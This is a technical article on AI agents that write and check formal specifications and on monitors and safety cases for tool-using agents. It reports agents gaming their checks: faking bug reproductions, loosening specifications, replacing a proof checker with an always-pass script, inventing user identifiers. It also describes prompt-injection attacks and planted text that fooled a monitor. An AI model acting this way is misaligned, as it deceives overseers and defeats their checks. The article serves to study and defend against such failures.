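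In May 2026, the leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Their invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. Most did well on the simple locks and much worse on the distributed systems. In the original 2025 tests, four models tried to specify etcd's Raft library directly from the source code. Only Claude Sonnet 4's specification reached the conformance phase, where it scored 7.69%.

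These results come from language models without specialized tools. In the same post, the team reports that its own agent system, Specula, gets full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's tasks. Even full scores cover only the recorded traces and the invariants that people supplied.

### From source code to a reproduced bug

Specula, which Cheng and colleagues described in July 2026, gives coding agents such as Claude Code a set of tools and a fixed procedure. The agents also have to produce the invariants and the code for recording traces, whereas SysMoBench supplies both.

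The agents start by collecting invariants from the source code, its history, bug reports, tests and documentation. They must cite evidence for each one. About a fifth of the invariants are general rules of a protocol, and the others concern a particular implementation. For etcd, the agents wrote that a server never treats a log entry as committed before the entry is in durable storage:

```
\A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= durable_storage[s]
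```

This rule would be wrong for MongoDB. To make writes faster, operators can configure MongoDB to report a write as committed once a majority of nodes have it in memory. The agents found this decision in the project's history and wrote a weaker invariant, which requires only that the server has the entry in its own log:

```
\A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= Len(log[s])
```

Next, the agents write a specification of the code, using the invariants to decide how much detail to include. For a hash table that several threads use at once, they modelled the individual slots, because one invariant forbids losing an entry. They left out the function that assigns keys to slots, because no invariant depends on it.

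The agents note which code each action describes, so they know where to add log statements. They run the instrumented system, and TLC checks the traces against the specification. If a trace doesn't match, an agent can use a debugger to go back from the line where TLC stopped to the step where the specification and the code first diverged. The agent then repairs the specification or the log statements.

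Once the traces match, TLC searches for violations of the invariants. To keep the search manageable, the agents derive smaller specifications for particular situations, such as a change in the set of voting servers. They disable irrelevant actions in these specifications and merge several steps into one.

Finally, an agent tries to reproduce each violation in the real system. The counterexample gives the order of events, so the agent writes a test that forces this order, often by inserting pauses. The agent is not allowed to put the system into an illegal state, call private functions or change the system's logic. In a library that the GCC compiler uses for parallel programs, the agents reproduced a deadlock that had been in the code since 2021. The deadlock occurred only if one thread finished its task after all the others had gone to sleep, and a well-placed pause made it occur every time.

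### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs. Of these, 207 were new and 42 were known but not yet fixed. Model checking revealed 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. A complete check took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours, with a median of 3.7, and the median cost was $57.

The researchers had reported 89 of the bugs by the time of the paper. Developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. They had not yet confirmed any of the 15 new bugs in MongoDB or the new one in etcd's Raft library.

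Cheng and colleagues state that Specula produced no false positives. In the 14 systems they checked with the latest version, it reproduced all 136 bugs in the real code, though two had no serious consequences. This is strong evidence that the code behaves as the counterexamples predict. That behaviour is a fault only if the violated invariant is a real requirement, so the developers' confirmations are also important.

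The procedure contributed a lot to these results, as did the strength of the underlying model. On five of the systems, Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with Claude Code alone and with Claude Code plus the standard TLA+ tools. They scored the specifications with SysMoBench's method, using invariants that they wrote by hand:

| Arrangement | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
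| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Opus 4.8 | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula, Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula, Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula, Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The agents had to repair their first attempts at the specification for all 48 systems, the invariants for 36 and the log statements for 33. Of the mistakes they corrected while matching code and specification, 60.5% were in the description of the system's behaviour, 22.2% in the log statements and 17.3% in the invariants. One round of repair fixed 91.3% of the errors in specifications and invariants, and none took more than four rounds.

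Many apparent bugs also turned out to be errors in the specification or the invariants. Of the violations that the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs. The agents dismissed another 48.8% with evidence from the system and used what they learned to correct the specification or the invariants.

The hardest invariant to get right concerned a pair of network gateways. An agent first wrote that the two are never both on standby, but TLC found legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other. The agent revised the invariant after each exception, and it took four revisions to get it right.

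### A repair that accepts every trace

An agent asked to make a trace match a specification can always do so by loosening the specification. Cheng and colleagues call such a repair overfitted. For example, if the specification rejects a trace of an election, the agent could let every server vote for any candidate at any time. The trace would then match, but so would elections that the real system forbids.

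A less obvious case occurred in the specification of Kudu, a data storage system that uses Raft. When a follower receives log entries from the leader, it should delete its own entries only if they conflict with the new ones. To make a trace match, the agent changed the specification so that the follower always replaced the end of its log with the entries in the message.

In an ordinary run this makes no difference, because new entries arrive in order and belong at the end of the log. The repaired specification therefore passed trace validation. The difference appears when an old message arrives late. Suppose that three servers store log entries called a, b, x and y, and that server 1 is the leader:

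| Step | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 has committed x, which is on two of three servers | a, b, x | a, b, x | a, b |
| Server 2 receives a delayed copy of the message containing b | a, b, x | a, b | a, b |
| Server 2 becomes leader with server 3's vote, and they commit y | a, b, x | a, b, y | a, b, y |

In the second step, server 2 replaces everything after entry `a` with `b`, which deletes `x`. A majority of the servers now lack a committed entry, so the next leader can put a different one in its place. The agents had written an invariant, `StateMachineSafety`, that forbids this by requiring any two servers to have the same entry at every position both have committed. Servers 1 and 2 violate it because both have committed position 3, but one has `x` there and the other has `y`. Model checking against this invariant exposed the bad repair. In the correct repair,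 the follower deletes entries only if there is a conflict.

Microsoft's CCF team had found almost the same fault, *Truncation from early AE*, but in its real code. TLC's counterexample would look much the same whether the code or only the specification is wrong, so Specula needs the reproduction step to try the sequence on the real system.

### Why both checks are necessary

Trace validation and model checking constrain a specification from opposite sides. If the traces are complete and `B_spec` is again the set of behaviours that the specification allows, the two checks require:

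recorded behaviours ⊆ `B_spec` ⊆ behaviours that satisfy the invariants

Trace validation tests the first inclusion, and model checking tests the second. An agent can pass trace validation by loosening actions until `B_spec` contains every behaviour, but model checking will then fail because some of those behaviours violate the invariants. It can pass model checking by removing actions until the system does nothing, but the traces will then fail validation.

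If a recorded behaviour violates an invariant, no specification can both allow that behaviour and satisfy the invariant. An honest agent then has to report a bug in the code or show that the invariant is wrong.

However, many specifications may fit between the two limits, and some are wrong. In the first section's example, a runtime executes the same approved call twice, and trace validation rejects this even though `NoUnapprovedRun` holds. An agent could repair the specification by letting `Execute` apply to a call that has already run. Both checks would then succeed, but a runtime with this fault could pay the same refund twice. To rule out this repair, the specification would need another invariant that allows each approval to be used only once.

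### Keeping up with changes to the code

Each check costs $57 and takes a few hours, so a team could afford to update its specification after every significant change. One of GCC's developers asked the Specula team to check a proposed faster version of a component before it became part of the library. Specula found a bug in the new version, as well as the old deadlock, in about six hours. People then spent an hour and a half confirming the two bugs.

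This could have helped Marić, whose model of the ckBTC contract became outdated within weeks because nobody was updating it. But Cheng and colleagues evaluated Specula by the bugs it found, not by how well it maintains a specification over many versions. The SysMoBench team is still looking for ways to measure how maintainable generated specifications are.

When people maintain the specification, they learn from a mismatch that the code has changed in a way they may not have intended. They lose this warning if an agent immediately changes the specification to match the code.

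Suppose a developer accidentally removes the lock that prevents the ckBTC contract from using a deposit twice. An ordinary conformance check would fail because the specification requires the lock, but a repairing agent might remove the lock from the specification too. TLC could still catch the mistake, because without the lock the contract can issue more ckBTC than it has bitcoins, which violates the main invariant. Copying the bug into the specification would then produce a useful counterexample, as it did at CCF. But if no invariant covers what the lock protects, both the conformance check and TLC will pass, and the bug will stay in the specification.

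Invariants have to come from a source other than the behaviour they are meant to check. Specula's agents cited code and comments as evidence for 87% of their invariants, and documentation or reference literature for only 20% (an invariant can have several sources). Comments often explain what the developers intended, but an agent that infers a rule from faulty code may write the fault into the rule.

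Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a similar effect in ordinary software tests. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests protected the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. After several later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so.

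These percentages come from tests for Python functions and may not carry over to invariants for distributed systems. But the language model in the experiment revised each test until it passed on the given code, just as a repairing agent revises a specification until it accepts the traces.

*Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) cites the same tendency of language models as one reason for requiring an executable demonstration of every bug. Specula's reproduction step serves this purpose and is good at eliminating false alarms, but it can't find a bug that the invariants permit, because TLC produces no counterexample for it to reproduce.

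### Who may change the invariants

Specula lets its agents change an invariant only if they have strong evidence from the code, its history or the documentation that it was wrong or unnecessary. They may not change one just to remove a violation. When a repaired specification violates an invariant, the agent has to decide whether the specification, the code or the invariant is at fault.

Cheng and colleagues argue that later steps will expose a wrong decision:

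- If the agent takes a real bug for a mistake in the specification, it will forbid the behaviour, and trace validation will then reject the specification.
- If it takes a mistake in the specification for a real bug, it will fail to reproduce the bug.
- If it gets an invariant wrong, the process will keep going round without reaching agreement.

The first argument holds only if a recorded trace contains something that the changed specification forbids. Many of the bugs Specula finds need an order of events that ordinary test runs seldom produce. The third argument works for invariants that are too strict, like the one about the gateways, because TLC keeps finding violations. An invariant that is too weak causes no violations, so the process finishes early and appears to have succeeded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not capture every property a system should have,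 and that they can't formally guarantee what the agents do.

The restriction also works only if agents obey it. With the weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction step. The agents correctly gave up on 33 of them but faked reproductions of the other six by putting the running system into an illegal state, which their instructions prohibited. With Opus 4.8, the researchers saw no such violations.

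*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that was rewarded for writing verified programs and learned to cheat without breaking any rules. It found tasks with weak specifications and submitted trivial programs, which the verifier correctly accepted because they met those specifications.

*TLAPS-Bench*, from some of the same researchers as Specula, enforces a stricter rule by technical means. Its agents write proofs about TLA+ specifications but can't edit the specifications or the properties they have to prove. A separate, clean copy of the proof checker then checks their proofs. These precautions were justified, because the researchers saw agents try to cheat. One added a false assumption, from which anything follows, another relied on an auxiliary fact it had not proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with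 a script that always reported success.

A requirement that cannot be changed during a proof task may itself be wrong. *TLAPS-Bench* reports 46 problems found in the specifications while the tasks were being prepared, of which 35 were fixed. For example, MongoDB's specification of transactions wrongly allowed one transaction to read data as of two different times. This could happen only with two routers (the servers that forward requests), and the engineers had run the model checker with one. An agent noticed the problem, but it had to be corrected outside the proof task.

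An agent runtime could combine the two approaches. The AI agent that maintains the specification could propose a change to an invariant and give its evidence, but a person responsible for the requirement would have to accept the change. TraceFix, which also uses a language model to repair protocols from counterexamples, would need a similar rule for its tasks' requirements.

The meaning of the invariants depends on other parts of the specification, so protecting their text is not enough. As the first section explained, removing "cancel" from `Destructive` allows unapproved cancellations without changing `NoUnapprovedRun`.

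An agent could even get the same result without changing the main specification. Suppose the runtime skips the approval step and cancels an order, so the trace shows a proposal followed directly by an execution. The agent could change the trace specification so that a single log line stands for both `Approve` and `Execute`. Composing actions is often legitimate, as it was at CCF, but here TLC would fill in an approval that nobody gave, and the trace would pass.

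A reviewer therefore also has to check changes to the constants, to any action that writes to a variable in an invariant, and to the rules that match log lines to actions. The last trick would not work on the approval gate if the trace specification could add an approval only when the log records a person giving it.

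## Checking recorded agent runs against temporal rules

A check for unapproved tool calls works only if the log records approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran a formal monitor over thousands of published recordings of AI agents and found that the recordings almost never include approvals (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

### How a monitor decides a rule about the past

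They wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic. Formulas in this logic can refer to earlier moments (temporal), to all objects of some kind (first-order) and to time limits (metric). The rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every object a", → means "implies", and ♦ means "now or at some earlier moment".

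A monitor for this rule reads the log once and keeps a set of the objects that someone has approved. At each approval it adds an object to the set, and at each destructive action it looks the object up. These two logs differ only in the order that the agent cancels:

| Log | Event | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | @1 approved(123) | 123 | – |
| | @2 destructive(123) | 123 | no violation |
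| Rejected | @1 approved(123) | 123 | – |
| | @2 destructive(124) | 123 | violation |

*Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) describes a monitoring algorithm for Android phones that needs only the current and previous steps, so the resources it uses per event don't grow with the length of the log.

Rules with time limits require more memory to check. MonPoly, the monitor Kekatos and colleagues used, stores all relevant events within the time limit, according to *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019). In one example, an agent may export data only if someone has consented within the past 24 hours. If the consent came at hour 0, MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12 but rejects one at hour 48. After a new consent at hour 50, it accepts an export at hour 60.

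Like Amazon's PObserve, MonPoly checks only the stated rules, so it too would miss an approved cancellation that runs twice.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of this form. The rules require approval before an agent destroys something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out, or operates a device or changes its settings.

They applied the rules to recordings from two collections of attacks. AgentDojo plants instructions in e-mails and other data that an agent reads, and records whether the agent carries them out. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. The AgentDojo figures below are for agents based on GPT-4o:

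| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

No agent ran during the study, so the figures count alarms, not prevented attacks. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. The rules also raised alarms on 29.3% of ordinary runs, so they are too imprecise for automatic blocking, though useful for selecting runs for human review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

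Three other monitors flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, including VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. MonPoly therefore almost certainly evaluated the rules correctly. The agreement is not evidence that the log was accurate, because all four monitors read the same events.

In a third collection, R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, which a rule about the order of tool calls can't detect.

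### Why the rules only detected risky actions

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings contains an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains do. If the log never contains `approved(a)`, the second half of the rule is always false, and the monitor flags every destructive action. A list of suspicious tool names would have produced the same alarms. Ordinary banking tasks also involve moving money, which explains the many false alarms there.

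A recorded approval may also mean little. In STAC's chain 395, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor's log for this chain is:

```
@309 approval(395)
@310 destructive(395)
```

The monitor accepts this log because an approval precedes the deletion, but that approval is the agent's own call to `confirm_for_deletion`. All of STAC's chains are attacks, so the monitor missed an attack here. The number 395 identifies the chain, not the deleted object, so a single approval would also cover every later action in the chain.

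Better log processing can't recover the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything afterwards. STAC's users send several messages, and a strict search of those messages finds permission in 39 chains, but it comes before the harmful step in only three of them.

Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require the agent to ask for permission before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recordings (52.5%), the user gives permission before the change. The researchers conclude that a benchmark should combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks, since τ-bench contains no attacks.

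The three attack collections also record only the order of the calls, not real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as the one about consent. MonPoly can evaluate such rules on these logs, but the logs can't be used to measure how often agents break the rules.

An agent runtime with an approval step receives the reviewer's answer in its own code, so it can log the approval as a separate event instead of having to search for it in a conversation, as these benchmarks do.

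### Where a value came from

Some rules worked better because the recordings contained the data they needed. In two AgentDojo runs, for example, the agent makes the same calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The runs differ in the provenance of the account number, meaning where it came from. In the first, the money goes to a supplier whose account is among the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an e-mail.

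Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the rule about payments with one that flags a transfer only if the payee is not in earlier account data:

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p))

Compared with the original payment rule alone, this reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0% of ordinary runs. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 such runs with various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for e-mail recipients brought a smaller improvement.

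However, the monitor now depends on a log that contains untrusted text. The researchers added one line of such text to each flagged run, and the program that prepares the log parsed it as account data. The monitor then accepted 94% of the 403 banking attacks it had previously flagged. Under the rule for e-mail recipients, it accepted 99% of the 203 attacks it had flagged. The agent had already carried out the attacks in these recordings, so the added line only had to change the monitor's verdict.

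The fix is to count a payee as known only if it appears in the reply to a lookup the agent actually made. With this change, the planted lines had no effect, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it could still evade the monitor.

The weak rule and the repaired one give identical results on the original recordings, so an engineer who tests a monitor only on ordinary logs would not notice the weakness. An agent runtime can supply the necessary link between lookup and reply because it makes the call and receives the answer. It should assign the identifiers that connect the two rather than read them from the content.

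### Mislabelled tools

Before MonPoly can check a recording, a program has to translate tool calls into events such as `destructive` or `approval`. The program in this study looked for certain strings in the tools' names, and Kekatos and colleagues found several errors in this translation:

- The string `ack`, meant for "acknowledge", also occurs in "slack". Calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` therefore counted as approvals.
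- The string `authorize` occurs in `list_authorized_personnel`, which only displays a list.
- The string `transaction` occurs in `get_most_recent_transactions`, so looking up past payments counted as making one.

The first error affected 595 calls, and each one suppressed all later alarms in its run. Wrongly recognizing an approval is more dangerous than wrongly recognizing a risky action, because it suppresses alarms instead of raising a false one.

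After the corrections, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. The labels are still imperfect, as the program agreed with the researchers' hand-assigned labels on 47 of 54 tools. With the same rules and monitor, using the hand-assigned labels would raise detection to 79.9%, but also raise false alarms to 43.9%.

A runtime's developers can assign each tool to a class when they register it, instead of guessing the class from the tool's name. They then have to keep these assignments up to date. If a new tool deletes records and nobody marks it as destructive, the monitor will ignore it.

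### Twelve fields for an agent's log

Kekatos and colleagues propose that the log should contain twelve fields for each event. These are the fields, each with an example of a rule that needs it:

| Field | Example of a rule that needs it |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | An approval expires after 24 hours. |
| `actor` | Only a person can approve a refund, not the agent. |
| `tool` | The agent may not use the payment tool for this task. |
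| `action` | Every deletion needs an approval, whichever tool performs it. |
| `object` | The approval must be for the order that the agent cancels. |
| `recipient` | Money may go only to known payees. |
| `source` | The payee's account must come from a lookup. |
| `approval_id` | Each approval permits only one call. |
| `session_id` | An approval from another session doesn't count. |
| `state_before` | The agent may cancel only orders that haven't shipped. |
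| `state_after` | After a cancellation, the order's status must be "cancelled". |
| `trust_domain` | Text from outside the company can't make a payee known. |

The attack collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. They lack the timestamp, the approval and session identifiers, the states and the trust domain. According to the researchers, a runtime has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little effort. But the approval identifiers remain empty if users never get a chance to approve anything.

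Even twelve fields are not quite enough for the approval gate, because its log must include both the approved and the executed arguments. The list has no field for a call's other arguments, such as the amount of a refund, although Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying an approval to the exact payee and amount.

### What the monitor receives

Even if the log is complete, a monitor can't reliably check a rule when a filter removes information needed to check it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a monitor sees enough to check a rule. If two runs look the same to the monitor, the rule must give the same result for both. Otherwise, no monitor with that view can be right about both runs.

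Ferrando built AgenticRV, a system that passes events from an agent to several monitors, each with its own view. In one experiment, an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. The approval happened in the agent framework LangGraph, while the agent sent the report through the tool protocol MCP. Of eight requests to send a report, six were unsafe and two were safe:

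| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All events, with the incident's identifier | 0 | 0 |
| All events, without the identifier | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifier, an approval for incident A also allowed a report about incident B. When the monitor received only the MCP events, which included no approvals, it blocked everything.

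Filtering can also distort a rule about recency. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If someone drops diagnostic events to save space, an old approval will appear more recent, and the monitor may accept it.

The log must also distinguish attempted calls from completed ones. If the runtime blocks an unapproved call, the attempt stays in the log. A monitor that forbids such attempts would report a violation from then on, and a runtime that blocks calls whenever the monitor reports a violation would reject all later calls, including approved ones. AgenticRV instead checks whether the current call is allowed, given what has actually happened so far.

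Ferrando proves that such a check prevents all forbidden effects if three conditions hold: every call passes through the check, nothing relevant changes between the check and the call, and the runtime blocks the call if a verdict is missing or late. The second condition can fail when an agent makes several calls at once, as in the AgentCore example of three simultaneous transfers.

In another experiment, AgenticRV combined a monitor for the order of events with one that inspected the content of reports. Of 34 calls, six were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of the unsafe calls through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe calls. Ferrando constructed these cases to show that the monitors complement each other, so the results don't estimate how well the system would work in practice. A simple monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call.

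### What blocking does to the task

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Their system blocked up to 94% of the calls that broke a rule. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without a violation, mainly because the models invented user identifiers to get past authentication. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends checking such identifiers against real records, and found no system that fully does this. A rule could do this by requiring each identifier to come from an earlier lookup, as the repaired payee rule does.

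The survey rates the evidence for this "verifier tax" as very low, the bottom of its four-level scale, because it comes from one study in a narrow setting. The survey also describes a counterexample, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, which makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

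How a runtime reacts to a violation can therefore matter as much as detecting it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two reactions. AgentLTL is a language for rules about tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". It checks what it can before each call. A rule with "eventually" can't fail until the run ends, so AgentLTL checks it afterwards. The result is a score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules the agent followed.

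The researchers gave seven models artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 calls in a prescribed order. Under "block and warn", AgentLTL blocked a wrong call once but let it through if the agent repeated it. Under "soft block", it ended the run after repeated violations. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
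| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models, but three scored lower with soft blocking than with no enforcement. "Block and warn" would be unsuitable for approvals, because an agent could cancel an order without approval by trying twice. An average score also doesn't show which rules the agent broke, and one unapproved payment may matter more than many calls in the wrong order.

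Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model. Its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. But if developers use the same rules for training and monitoring, a mistake in a rule affects both, so the monitor won't reveal it. One of their rules required every name in an answer to appear in a tool's output. Unexpectedly, a model could satisfy it by refusing to answer, since a refusal contains no names.

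*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plan in advance to avoid blocked calls. The agent writes its plan in a small language with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it, otherwise refuse". The program verifier Dafny then checks that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path follows the company's rules. If the check fails, the agent can try up to eight more times. A monitor still checks every call while the agent works, and if it blocks one, the agent uses the plan to decide how to continue.

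Because Soteria has the whole plan, it can also check requirements about later steps, such as the rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks only past calls can't determine whether the agent will do this.

On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formalized rules, while other methods reached at most 93% compliance. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% with the best alternative method. GPT-5.4-mini agents with verified plans but no monitor committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks, because they could deviate from their plans, as in TraceFix.

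Soteria can be expensive in conversations, since the agent needs a new plan after each message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without checks. For longer tasks on files and documents, which needed only one plan, the average cost fell from $0.97 without checks to $0.43 with Soteria. The share of these tasks that Opus completed also fell, from 30.2% to 18.6%, but in the unchecked runs Opus completed only 11.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule.

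### From English to a formula

All these systems need someone to turn a company's requirements into formulas. Language models can write formulas that look right but have the wrong meaning. For example, a model might translate "every cancellation needs an earlier approval" into a formula that also accepts an approval given later. The formula is syntactically valid, so a monitor can check runs against it without any error.

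*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of the translations, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic used with MonPoly, between 44.4% and 86.11% of the formulas were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities in the text.

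GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. But two newer systems built for temporal logic also produce valid formulas much more often than correct ones. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas had valid syntax and 27.8% were correct. In *LTLGuard* (2026), which uses small models, one of the best results was 92.8% valid and 67.1% correct. The tests differ in difficulty, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

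As a partial safeguard, *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates each formula back into English, asks a language model to compare the result with the original requirement, and withholds the formula if they differ too much. In one example, it withheld a formula mainly because the time limits didn't match. The comparison can't help if the original requirement is wrong or incomplete.

People therefore still have to review the formulas. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then compared them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Even so, they later corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones when they examined the results. They measured Soteria's 100% compliance against the same formulas that its monitor enforces, so a wrong formula would not have lowered that figure.

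## How drift would undermine a safety case for an agent runtime

A company that lets an agent cancel orders may have to convince its customers, an insurer or a regulator that this is safe. It could cite a verified specification and conformance checks that the runtime passed. But those checks cover only the runtime as it was when engineers ran them, and the runtime keeps changing.

### The parts of a safety case

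A British defence standard defines a safety case much as the first section does. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, adopts the standard's definition in its 2024 overview, *Safety cases at AISI*. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, does too.

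A safety case has four kinds of content:

- The **claim** is the statement that the company wants others to accept.
- The **argument** explains why several smaller claims together imply it.
- The **evidence** supports the smallest claims, for example with proofs, test results or logs.
- The **assumptions** are what the case takes for granted.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. If a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong, they can follow the branches up to see which claims relied on it.

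Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the debate about them for the most advanced AI systems is at an early stage.

### A short case for the approval gate

Suppose the main claim is that the support agent never cancels an order unless a person has approved that cancellation. With the approval gate from the first section, four smaller claims can support it:

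| Name | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The specification expresses what the company wants. | review by the people responsible for orders |
| Design | The specification allows no unapproved cancellation. | TLC's result or a proof |
| **Conformance** | **The deployed runtime behaves as specified.** | trace validation, generated tests |
| Routing | The agent can cancel orders only through the runtime's gate. | access rights, the order system's records |

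The argument is that every cancellation by the agent goes through the gate, the runtime does only what the specification allows, and the specification doesn't allow an unapproved cancellation. Under the requirement claim, "unapproved" means the same thing in the specification as it does to the company. The case also assumes that reviewers read the requests, that nobody can forge their answers, and that the order system cancels the order named in the call.

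The design claim can't become outdated unless someone edits the specification. The conformance claim connects the specification to the system customers use, so any update to the runtime can make it false.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) requires, as Ferrando does, that every relevant call go through the gate and that nothing relevant change before the call runs. It also defines a deployment as a particular combination of model, prompt, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Evidence about one deployment doesn't count for another unless a separate argument connects them.

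No AI developer seems to have published a safety case that relies on such a conformance claim. In 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that most developers of frontier (the most capable) models didn't use approaches based on formal proofs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that rudimentary safety cases were feasible at the time, but that the models' opaque inner workings were an obstacle to complete ones. A runtime is ordinary code, so this obstacle doesn't affect the conformance claim. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), most research on monitoring specifies local safeguards and doesn't connect requirements, runtime evidence and documents for auditors.

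### Four changes to the gate

Suppose that all four claims were true when the company launched the agent. Each of the following changes then makes one of them false:

| Change | False claim | Accepted by | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime rewrites arguments after approval. | conformance | trace validation with event names only | trace validation with the executed arguments |
| A retry executes a call twice. | conformance | a monitor for `NoUnapprovedRun` | trace validation, if the log contains every attempt |
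| A new tool cancels orders without logging. | routing | every check of the runtime's log | comparison with the order system's records |
| Someone loosens the specification until the tests pass. | requirement | TLC and trace validation | review of the edit, saved traces that must fail |

A runtime can drift by changing a tool call's arguments after a reviewer has approved them. For example, customers sometimes mistype order numbers, so a developer adds code that corrects them just before the tool runs. A reviewer approves the cancellation of order 123, the new code changes the number to 124, and the runtime cancels order 124.

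As with the incomplete logs discussed earlier, TLC accepts this run if the log contains only event names. The runtime can instead log a hash of the arguments with each event. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and different data practically never have the same one:

| Event | Hash of the arguments |
|---|---|
| Propose(c1) | 7f3a |
| Approve(c1) | 7f3a |
| Execute(c1) | b20c |

TLC now rejects the third line, because the specification requires the approved arguments. This works only if the runtime calculates the last hash from the request it sends. If the log statement comes before the correction, or copies the hash from the approval, all three lines contain the same hash. The runtime must also write the arguments in a fixed format before hashing them, or a harmless change in field order would cause a false alarm.

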